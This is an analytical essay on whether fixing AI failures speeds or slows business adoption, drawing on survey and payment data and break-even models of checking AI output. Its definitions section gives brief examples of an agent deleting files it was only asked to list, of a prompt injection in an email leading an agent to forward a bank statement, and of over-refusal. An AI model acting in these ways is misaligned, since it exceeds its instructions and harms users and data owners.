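# Does fixing AI failures speed up or slow down adoption?

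## What counts as a failure, a fix and adoption

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. They also fail in ways that ordinary software mostly does not, by producing invented facts, acting outside their instructions, leaking data or following an attacker's commands. Developers put a good deal of work into making these failures rarer, but the effect of that work on how much companies and consumers use AI is less clear than it may seem.

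Fixing a failure might increase use by making the product more reliable, but it can also remove something customers liked or make the system refuse harmless requests. Customers may not notice an improvement, and those who do may already pay for a rival's AI. If they switch, the total number of paying customers stays the same. Use has also grown quickly while the failures persisted. Among US businesses on the payments platform Ramp, the share paying for AI rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026.

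### Failures

A **hallucination** is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. For example, a student asks a chatbot for books on a topic, and one of the books it lists, with an author and publisher, does not exist.

**Misbehaviour** means an AI system doing something its user or developer did not want, such as exceeding its instructions or hiding a problem. For example, an office manager asks an agent to list the duplicate files in a shared folder, and the agent deletes them.

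A **security failure** is a data leak or an attack that makes the system act against its owner. The attack most specific to AI is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. For example, someone asks an agent to summarise their email, one message contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward a bank statement to an outside address, and the agent does so.

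Hallucinations and leaks affect different people. A hallucination usually reaches the user first, and the user can sometimes check it. A leak may harm an employer or its customers while the user who caused it never finds out. So fewer hallucinations could plausibly change what users want, while fewer leaks are more likely to matter to whoever is held responsible for the damage.

### Corrections and safeguards

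A fix can be a correction, which makes the system right more often, or a safeguard, which is a restriction, filter or refusal that the developer adds to prevent harm. For example, a safeguard might require an agent to ask before it deletes anything, or block certain answers. Both kinds of fix reduce failures, but they can have opposite effects on how useful the product is.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly. A correction that lets it look up facts fixes 10 of the wrong answers, leaving 90 right and 10 wrong. A safeguard instead blocks the 25 least certain answers, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are right, leaving 70 right, 5 wrong and 25 unanswered. The safeguard removes more failures than the correction, but leaves the user with fewer useful answers than before.

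Whether the safeguard leaves a user better off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer provides a benefit *v* and a wrong one does harm *c*, the original chatbot's net benefit is 80*v* − 20*c* and the safeguarded one's is 70*v* − 5*c*. The safeguard helps only when *c* is more than two-thirds of *v*, which is probably true for someone checking a drug dose and false for someone who wants dinner ideas. The correction helps both of them. Blocking a harmless request is called an over-refusal, and a product with many over-refusals can lose users even as its failure rate falls.

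The same fix can both improve a model and limit it. For example, training a model to admit uncertainty makes it more honest but also makes it withhold some answers that would have been right, so it is useful to weigh the size of both effects when assessing any fix.

### Adoption, depth of use and supplier share

Adoption means that a person or organisation used or paid for AI at all in a stated period. Depth of use is how much work people give to AI and how much of that work runs without human review. Supplier share is the proportion of businesses or spending that goes to one AI company. A fix can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, if a firm that already pays for a chatbot starts letting an AI agent answer customers unsupervised, its depth of use increases but adoption figures stay the same.

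Estimates for 2026 of the share of businesses that have adopted AI range from a fifth to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of these estimates, which come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, payment data from Ramp, and the official survey summarised in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Estimate | Who is in the sample | What counts as adoption |
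|---|---|---|
| Nearly nine in ten (McKinsey, May to June 2026, as given by Benaich) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries; countries with larger economies weigh more | The respondent reports regular AI use in at least one business function |
| 55.9% (Ramp, September 2026) | More than 85,000 US businesses that pay through Ramp | At least one payment for an AI product or service in the month |
| 19.8% (U.S. Census Bureau, answers collected up to May 3, 2026) | A nationally representative sample of US businesses | The business reports using AI in any business function in the previous two weeks |

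Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from who is in the sample. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau counts every firm once, whatever its size, and most are small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. Those large firms had the highest rate of AI use in the Census Bureau's spring figures, at 37%, while fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees reported any use.

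Weighting by employment closes only part of the gap, though. Allen compares the Census Bureau's adoption rate of 18% of firms in late 2025 with an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reweighted Census data from about the same months by employment and got 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Allen thinks the mix of firms is the biggest driver, and that question wording and pressure on executives to report AI use matter less. The reweighted figure suggests that these two factors matter more than Allen thinks.

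Measured adoption depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Some respondents who used AI for hiring or accounting answered no, according to Census interviews quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), published by the St. Louis Fed, reports that measured adoption went from about 10% to 17% after the change. It also projects, from European surveys that ask separately about eight specific AI technologies, that around 34% of US firms should have been using AI for some purpose in early 2025. Even the broader question may therefore be catching only about half of the firms that use AI.

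The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces all three versions. Reported use hardly changed. It was 24.6% in the last survey under the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% under the new one, according to a table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses were unsure whether they use it after the change, up from 10 to 11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused this increase.

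By contrast, Ramp's figure is based on real payments. It misses free tools, staff using personal accounts and AI features inside other software, as Ramp and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) between them point out. A payment also does not prove that anyone uses the product. Ramp believes its figure understates adoption. That may be right for its own customers, but firms that run their spending through such a platform are probably keener on new software than the average US business.

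Part of the gap between Ramp's 55.9% and the Census Bureau's 19.8% comes from their dates, since Ramp's figure is for September and the Bureau's is for the spring. Using the Bureau's early-October figure of 24.6% narrows the gap from 36 points to 31. The gap was also about 31 points in March, when the two estimates were 50.4% and 18.9%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). The two sources therefore disagree widely about the level of adoption but agree that it rose by between five and six points in roughly half a year. This match may be partly luck, because Ramp revised its method in June, as *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains. The agreement about the rise is more useful for judging fixes, because the effect of a fix should appear as a change in adoption.

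Some measures of adoption cannot show businesses giving up AI after a failure. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, and as a user if it pays in a given period. A shop that cancels its subscription after a chatbot invents a refund policy is no longer a user but still counts as an adopter.

Data on consumers and individual workers is more limited. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work and about 50% of the population used it outside work, but only 12% of workers had used it daily in the previous week.

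Adopters differ most in how deeply they use AI. In September, the median firm paying for AI on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $9,567.53. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp economist Kharazian (2026) estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses on the platform. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer functions. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

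How much of this work runs without review is harder to see. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at Sunday use, because agents that need no supervision could work then. Sunday's share of business use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use. This is suggestive, but low Sunday use could also come from unsupervised customer-service bots, which would be busiest when customers write. Customer-service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

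Supplier shares need careful reading because many businesses pay more than one supplier. In September, 43.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 55.9% paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.5% paid both. A firm that adds a second supplier after a fix is not a new adopter and has not left its first supplier.

### The argument

There are two routes by which fixing failures could speed up adoption. The demand route runs through what users and buyers want, and it needs four premises:

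1. Failures hold people back from using AI, or from using it more.
2. Buyers can tell when failures become rarer.
3. The fix does not take away more than it gives.
4. The result is new use, and not a move between suppliers.

The route fails if any one of them is false. If the third is false, the fix slows adoption. If only the fourth is false, the supplier that made the fix still gains customers, so an AI company's willingness to pay for fixes is weak evidence about total adoption.

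The permission route exists because users often don't make the decision themselves. A hospital, a bank's security team or a government purchasing office may have to approve an AI system before anyone can work with it. Whether failures bother employees then makes little difference. They may want the tool anyway, but the approver has to be satisfied, and may judge it by an audit or a contract without ever trying it. A safeguard that irritates every user can therefore raise adoption, because it protects the approver while inconveniencing only the users.

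### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence would be a change in failures while price and ability stay the same, but this is rare in AI products because a new model usually makes fewer mistakes, does more and costs less per unit of work at the same time. On Ramp, the volume of tokens (the chunks of text by which suppliers bill) rose 37.1% between late September and late October 2026 while spending on them rose 8.9%, so the average price fell by about a fifth. An analyst would have to rule out the lower price as the cause before attributing the extra volume to fewer hallucinations.

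Changes in measurement can mislead in the same way. If a supplier had released a major fix in November 2025, the Census series would have shown adoption rising seven points right afterwards, entirely because of the new survey question.

A good test would give a randomly chosen half of a product's customers a version with fewer failures, at the same price and with the same underlying model, and then compare what each half does over the following months. A staggered rollout could come close if the order didn't depend on who wanted the product most. An accident could also come close, such as an update that makes failures more common until the developer reverses it. Asking people whether they would use a safer AI is much weaker evidence, since they can say yes without having to buy or use it.

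Holding ability constant is easy enough to define for a security fix. Reducing hallucinations while holding ability constant is partly a contradiction, because answering correctly is itself an ability. The practical version is to change accuracy on one kind of question and keep the system's other abilities the same.

Even a perfect experiment inside one company cannot test premise 4, because the company can see its own customers doing more with it but not whether they do less with a rival. Testing that premise requires data that follows customers across suppliers, as Ramp's does. Testing the permission route requires comparing organisations whose approver changed its decision after a fix with similar organisations whose approver did not. Randomising individual users cannot measure the effect of a rule that applies to all of them at once.

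## How reliable AI must be before people use it

Failures keep people from using AI for some tasks but not others, depending on how often the system fails, how much harm a failure does and how hard it is to catch. In a simple model of this decision, many reductions in failures should not change whether anyone uses AI, while a few should change it abruptly.

### Checked and unchecked use

Suppose a worker can hand a task to an AI system that succeeds with probability *p*. A correct result saves labour worth *V*, checking the result costs *c*, and an unnoticed error causes a loss *L*. (In the chatbot example above, *c* stood for the harm from a wrong answer, which is *L* here.) Assume for now that a check catches every error, and that after catching one the worker does the task by hand, as they would have without AI.

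Using AI and checking its output yields *pV* − *c* per task on average, while using it without checking yields *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Skipping the check is therefore better when the average loss from errors, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than the cost of checking, *c*, which happens when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. This threshold is a break-even reliability, a success rate above which one way of using AI yields more than the alternative.

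If *V* = $10 and *c* = $4, the break-even reliability is 0.80 when an unnoticed error costs $20 and 0.992 when it costs $500.

| Success rate | Checked use, either task | Unchecked use, *L* = $20 | Unchecked use, *L* = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5.00 | $7.00 | −$41.00 |
| 99% | $5.90 | $9.70 | $4.90 |
| 99.9% | $5.99 | $9.97 | $9.49 |

Raising the AI's reliability from 90% to 99% doesn't change whether the worker checks its output on either task. The worker already skips the check on the $20 task at 90%, and still needs it on the $500 task at 99%, because a 1% chance of losing $500 costs $5 on average and the check costs $4. At 99.9%, the worker can skip the check on the $500 task too, which raises the payoff from that task from $5.90 to $9.49.

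Raising reliability from 90% to 99% still adds $2.70 of value to each $20 task, so the buyer would pay more for the system and might find more such tasks worth handing over. But a survey of whether the buyer used AI or reviewed its output would show no change.

People start using AI at a separate threshold. Using AI and checking its output beats doing without AI once *p* exceeds *c*/*V*, which is only 40% here. So where checking is cheap, people should start using AI while it still fails often, and later fixes should mostly affect how deeply they use it. Where checking costs as much as doing the work, using AI and checking it never pays, so the buyer goes straight from no AI to unchecked AI. On the $500 task, this happens at about 98% reliability, so the improvement from 90% to 99% turns that buyer into an adopter.

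Real checks can also be more or less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check, with each extra minute finding fewer errors than the last. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and an unnoticed error wastes ten hours. To minimise total time, the worker should check for about 12 minutes when the system is right 90% of the time, for under a minute at 99%, and not at all above roughly 99.15%. In this example, improving the system from 90% to 99% removes most of the checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. The worker checks less as the system improves, so the share of results with an unnoticed error stays at 0.85%.

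Lijo also ran an experiment in which AI reviewers checked financial briefs, knowing the error rate and the cost of each check. Nearly all (96%) checked either nothing or everything, and they switched between the two near the break-even rate. That looks more like the all-or-nothing model than the gradual one. However, the reviewers were copies of one AI model with the costs written into their instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

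### Long tasks

Errors compound when an agent works through many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50). That rises to about 95% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and falls to about 0.5% at 90% per step. To reach the 99.2% that the $500 task required, each step would have to succeed about 99.984% of the time, a failure rate of about one in 6,200. The independence assumption makes these estimates too pessimistic for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes.

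Long tasks also have an advantage, because a person can let AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result. Adding steps lowers the chance that everything goes right but requires no extra checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds this advantage into an economic model of how firms assign work.

Using the numbers above, suppose each step saves $10 if the whole chain is right, and one $4 check at the end catches any failure, after which the worker redoes everything by hand. If each step has reliability *p*, a chain of *n* steps saves on average 10*p*ⁿ − 4/*n* dollars per step after the cost of the check. The best chain is 2 steps long at 90% reliability, 7 at 99% and 20 at 99.9%, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate roughly triples the amount of work between human checks. Improving reliability from 90% to 99%, which changed nothing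 for a single task, therefore increases depth of use considerably when tasks can be chained.

Real jobs have a limited number of steps, and AI is good at some and bad at others. Demirer and colleagues show that, as a result, gains arrive in jumps. A better system may change little until it becomes worthwhile to have AI do a longer chain of steps, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once. In their data, steps done by AI sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance, and a given kind of step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. These patterns fit the theory, but they describe where firms use AI now and don't test what happens when reliability rises.

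### Uneven reliability

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI system has one success rate, but AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks nearly the same. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyzes how this unevenness affects adoption.

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line, and it estimates the answers in between from the nearest known point on either side. The true answers follow Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, so estimates are accurate near a known point and worst in the middle of a long gap. Using AI on a task is worth 1 − σ²/*q* to the user, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and *q* is the user's tolerance for error. Not using AI is worth 0. The key assumption is that users know how accurate the system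 is on average but cannot see σ² for the task in front of them.

Users meet the system's weak spots more often than an average over gaps suggests, because long gaps take up more of the line and a random task is more likely to land in one. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error in a gap of average length. A user who has to accept or reject the system for all tasks at once will adopt it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

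Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates an average of 6 metres refuses to cross, although the engineer's average of 5 metres looks safe.

By the same arithmetic, two equal-sized fixes can have different effects. Adding a pillar in the middle of each 8-metre span reduces the average underfoot to 3.6 metres, and the walker crosses, but adding one in the middle of each 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6 metres, and the walker still refuses. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres in both cases. A developer could therefore raise its benchmark scores without winning new users if the gains came where the system was already strong.

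Users can rely on AI too little or too much. If the known points are half as dense as a user needs to adopt the system, the user refuses it, even though Gans's formula implies that it would be worth using on about 35% of tasks. If the points are twice as dense as necessary, the user relies on the system for everything, including the roughly 12% of tasks on which they would do better without it.

Showing people how uncertain an AI system is corrects two mistakes without making its answers more accurate. People who wrongly avoided the system start using it, and existing users stop giving it the tasks it does badly. Better warnings could therefore raise adoption and reduce use among people who already rely on the system, while leaving everyone better off.

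Improvements may also go unnoticed. Someone who has learned not to use AI for certain tasks gets no new evidence of how well it does them, so a later fix has no effect until they try again. Gans calls this the abstention trap. It seems plausible, but Gans offers theory and no data. The basic model also doesn't let users check individual results, which would make AI usable for many of the tasks that a cautious user refuses to give it.

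### Measuring reliability apart from ability

If failures are uneven, a buyer can't decide from a single accuracy score whether to stop checking the AI's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve other measures. They cover consistency (getting the same result on repeated runs), robustness (coping with reworded instructions or faulty tools), predictability (expressing confidence that matches the results) and safety (breaking few rules, and doing little harm when it does break them).

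Their measure of consistent outcomes differs from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p̂*, compute (2*p̂* − 1)² and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents can both be right 90% of the time and still score differently. An agent that fails on the same 10 tasks out of 100 every time scores 1, while one that has a 10% chance of failing on any task scores 0.64. A buyer can learn to keep those 10 tasks away from the consistent agent and perhaps stop checking the other 90. The inconsistent agent's failures have no such pattern to learn.

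Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. The agents' stated confidence became noticeably more accurate and they broke rules less often, but their consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

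These measures deliberately exclude gains that come from accuracy alone, so the failure rate, which is *p* in the simple model, could have fallen a lot despite slow progress on them. The test also used only two sets of tasks and did not cover models released since mid-2026. I take this as decent evidence that the pattern of failures has improved more slowly than their number.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, that agents working alone in high-stakes settings must be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time for unpredictable errors to stop mattering. If a check costs $4, the simple model gives those thresholds for unnoticed errors that cost $4,000 and $400,000, respectively. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the previous one, and doubt that current agents are on track. They concede that extending the recent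 trend in a straight line would bring full reliability within three years, but think a straight line is the wrong model.

### High-stakes work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety limits how fast AI can spread in work where errors do serious harm. Their main evidence is a review of about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about people, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, since it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside its tests, and they note that regulators often enforce this safety limit.

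High stakes also slow down improvement. A game-playing program can learn from millions of its own mistakes in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could gather realistic experience only as fast as they could safely put the cars on the road. In terms of the simple model, a large *L* raises the success rate buyers need and makes it slower to reach.

One of their examples partly contradicts this. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. One cause was that the developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. But hospitals were already using the tool when these failures were discovered, so safety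 concerns had not prevented its adoption. The case is better evidence that buyers don't know *p* than that unreliable products spread slowly.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about safety, fixing failures would remove only one obstacle to adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also list the need to build products, change how organisations work and navigate regulation. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic of their essay accepts that AI's reliability lags behind its abilities and that it spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but thinks they understate AI's impact.

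### When buyers don't know *p* or *L*

Break-even reliability is hard to apply because buyers seldom know how reliable an AI system will be on their own tasks or how much an error would cost them. A supplier's test scores come from different tasks, and a firm may not learn the cost of an error until one happens.

A firm that checks its AI's work can also estimate *p* by counting the errors. Lijo's rule of thumb is that the number of consecutive error-free results a buyer needs, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, is about 3 divided by that limit. An exact calculation gives 14 results for the $20 task, where the limit is 20%, and 373 for the $500 task, where the limit is 0.8%. The only extra work is keeping a record, since the firm is already checking the results.

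In Lijo's experiment, dropping the review would have saved money. The AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, about twice as many as the buyer needed to justify going without review. Drafting with a cheap model and reviewing with a stronger one cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the work alone, and the review caught nothing.

But counting results is slow for costly tasks. At 20 tasks a week, 373 results take more than four months, and a new version of the model arguably restarts the count. Even a system that is right 99.9% of the time, which is good enough to use unchecked, would make at least one error in 373 tasks about 31% of the time, and the buyer would have to keep testing. Buyers will therefore probably continue human review after a fix has made it unnecessary, possibly for a long time.

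Instead of estimating *L* exactly, the buyer can compare it with a threshold. Dropping the check saves money if an unnoticed error costs less than *c*/(1 − *p*). With a $4 check, that is $40 at 90% reliability, $400 at 99% and $4,000 at 99.9%. A manager who can't put a figure on an error may still know whether it costs more or less than $400. Lijo makes a similar calculation from an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that it handled badly. They took 31 minutes instead of 38, but 71% of them got the right answer, against 84.5% of those without AI. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes to correct.

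The reply is weaker for *L* than for *p*, because losses from AI agents are very uneven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Users can therefore learn little about the worst case from a few hundred ordinary results, so caution makes sense. In Lijo's model, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses nearly five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold.

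The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the loss. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker and an employer who lose different amounts when a task fails. If the worker bears only $40 of a $500 loss, the worker is better off skipping the check once the AI is more than 90% reliable, but the firm is better off only above 99.2%. At 95%, the worker skips the check and the firm loses an average of $15.50 per task. If the worker had checked, the firm would have gained $5.50. Huang and colleagues find that workers switch abruptly, so a slightly better system can move a worker from careful checking to none.

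Expensive checks have the same effect. Raising *c* from $4 to $9 lowers the threshold for unchecked use of the $500 task from 99.2% to 98.2%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that as agents take on longer work, automation gets cheaper faster than checking does, and firms respond by deploying AI unchecked instead of waiting. If so, failures slow adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and fixing them would speed it up less too. Theory alone can't settle this, and the answer depends partly on how many firms keep a human reviewer.

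## Whether failures are what holds adopters back

Premise 1 was that failures keep people from using AI, or from using it more. Surveys support the second part better than the first. Most firms with no plans to use AI give reasons that have little to do with failures, while firms that already use it often say security or inaccuracy keeps them from using it more. However, the evidence on non-users is much better because it comes from statistical agencies with large samples. Most surveys of users are small, and many are sponsored by sellers of AI products or advice.

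### Firms with no plans to use AI

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why not. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers from that state. Businesses could give more than one reason. About 63% said that AI did not apply to their business, 22% knew too little about it, 22% had privacy or security concerns, 7% thought it too expensive and 6% lacked skilled workers. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 13% said the technology was not mature enough, which was the closest answer to inaccuracy.

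Businesses elsewhere probably have similar reasons for not using AI, because North Carolina's businesses use AI and plan to use it at almost exactly the national rate, as the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that around 117,000 US businesses answered the survey, a response rate of about 10%. That rate is low, but the survey covers general business conditions, so firms wary of AI have no obvious reason to be more or less likely to answer. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, an earlier study of the same survey by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, also found that the most common reason was that AI did not apply to the business.

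The percentages cover only the 56% of North Carolina businesses that had no plans to use AI. About 12% of all businesses therefore cited privacy or security concerns, and about 7% cited doubts about AI's maturity. Even if no business gave both answers, at most a fifth of the state's businesses gave a reason that a fix could plausibly address. The true figure is lower, since some of them probably also said that AI did not apply to them. But only 19% of businesses were using AI at the time, so winning over half of that fifth would raise adoption by about half. Another 21% were unsure whether they would use AI, and the Bureau did not ask them for reasons.

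Canadian firms are even more likely to call AI irrelevant. HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026) reports that 52.7% of businesses in a Statistics Canada survey from July and August 2026 had no plans to use AI in the next 12 months. Of those, 79.1% said it wasn't relevant to what they produce, 10.8% had privacy or security concerns and 9.9% lacked knowledge of what AI can do. In the same survey a year earlier, 7.6% said the technology was not mature enough (Statistics Canada, 2025), down from 8.8% in Statistics Canada (2024).

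Eurostat's figures are hard to compare with the Census Bureau's because they cover only firms that had considered AI and did not use it. AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that in 2025, 70.3% of these firms cited a lack of expertise, 53.6% unclear legal consequences and 52.7% data protection, while only 17.8% said that AI was not useful to them. These firms were 11.1% of EU firms with at least ten employees. Another 20% used AI, so roughly 69% had never considered it. Many of those would presumably have told the Census Bureau that AI did not apply to them.

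| | North Carolina, winter 2025–26 | Canada, summer 2026 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reasons | Firms with no plans for the next six months (56% of firms) | Firms with no plans for the next 12 months (53%) | Firms that considered AI and do not use it (11%) |
| AI not relevant or not useful | 63% | 79.1% | 17.8% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Privacy, security or data protection | 22% | 10.8% | 52.7% |
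| Technology not mature enough | 13% | 7.6% (summer 2025) | No such option |

Eurostat's list has no option for inaccuracy either. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, gives eight reasons why medium and large firms don't use AI: missing expertise, data protection, legal uncertainty, missing data, incompatible systems, cost, ethics and lack of usefulness. A manager who tried a chatbot and got invented answers would have to choose "not useful" or a less accurate option. So the European figures show that data protection worries are common among firms that have thought about AI, but they can't show how many firms were put off by hallucinations.

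The answer "not relevant" may also hide failures. Suppose an accountant tries a chatbot on tax questions, gets two invented rules and gives up. If Statistics Canada asks a year later why the firm has no plans to use AI, the accountant may well answer that AI isn't relevant to their work.

Whether businesses call AI irrelevant seems to depend on the state of the technology. In the Canadian survey, the share of businesses with no plans to use AI fell from 66.7% in 2025 to 52.7% in 2026. Multiplying those shares by the proportion of these businesses that called AI irrelevant gives about 52% of all Canadian businesses in 2025 and about 42% in 2026. Their own work is unlikely to have changed enough in a year to explain that drop. Fewer AI failures may be part of the reason, but so may lower prices, new abilities and publicity.

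The same multiplication gives a different result for privacy and security. Firms with those concerns made up about 5.4% of all businesses in 2025 and 5.7% in 2026. The percentage that HCAMag reports rose from 8.1% to 10.8% almost entirely because the group of firms without plans shrank. So a small group of Canadian firms seems to have a real objection that the past year's improvements in AI did not remove. The percentages are small and Statistics Canada draws a new sample each time, so this is only suggestive.

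Large firms are the most likely to say that cybersecurity or privacy concerns limit their use of AI. Statistics Canada surveyed 21,105 businesses in spring 2026 and got answers from 9,251. Its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy as a limit, ahead of cost at 10.6%. The share naming cybersecurity or privacy was 30.0% among firms with at least 100 employees and 11.6% among firms with one to four.

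But large firms also use AI more, at 27.8% against 19.9% for the smallest. Information and cultural industries had the highest rate of use (42.3%) and the highest rate of cybersecurity or privacy concerns (30.9%). If these concerns mainly kept firms out, the groups with more concerns should use AI less, though large firms and firms in these industries may also have more to gain from AI as well as more to lose. It seems more likely that firms run into security problems once they try to do something substantial with AI.

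### Firms and professionals that already use AI

The strongest support for premise 1 comes from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. When asked about risks in general, 74% of respondents rated inaccuracy as highly relevant, and 72% rated cybersecurity as highly relevant.

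McKinsey chose respondents who are responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, so many of them have jobs that focus on these risks. McKinsey also sells advice on managing them. Only about 8% of the organisations reported an AI incident, the same as a year earlier. The gap between 74% and 8% could mean that caution prevents most incidents, that organisations don't notice them, or that the worry is out of proportion.

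Chief executives give different answers. Deloitte and HKU's *AI Adoption in Enterprise* covers more than 100 senior executives, 70% of them chief executives or heads of technology or information. Half blamed organisational and cultural factors for disappointing results from AI, 47% blamed execution and 39% technical constraints, while only 26% named risk and compliance. Part of the difference from McKinsey's result comes from the question, because scaling agents raises security problems that a chatbot pilot does not. But the answers also seem to depend on who is asked, with risk managers naming risk and chief executives naming the organisation.

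Security concerns have also not stopped large companies from expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the larger McKinsey survey behind the "nearly nine in ten" adoption estimate above. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share that had scaled agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. A survey can't rule out that the share would have risen faster without the security problems. About a fifth of respondents also said operating costs, including the price of tokens, had constrained their use.

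Smaller European firms mostly name cost and law as barriers. In a Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized firms used AI or software that helps to manage staff. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 50% cited high investment costs, 49% legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise. 49% did not trust such systems with decisions about staff, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. This distrust concerns decisions where a mistake would do the most harm to a person, and it seems to limit how far firms use these systems more than whether they adopt them.

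Security teams are a clearer case of failures holding back use. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of cybersecurity teams by the security company Flashpoint. It found that 25% used agents for defence, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering using them in the next one to two years and 20% had no plans. One respondent said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". An agent that blocks the wrong addresses can cut a company off from its own customers, so a large *L* in the model above would explain the reluctance. The teams also named data leakage, audits, regulation and cost as concerns.

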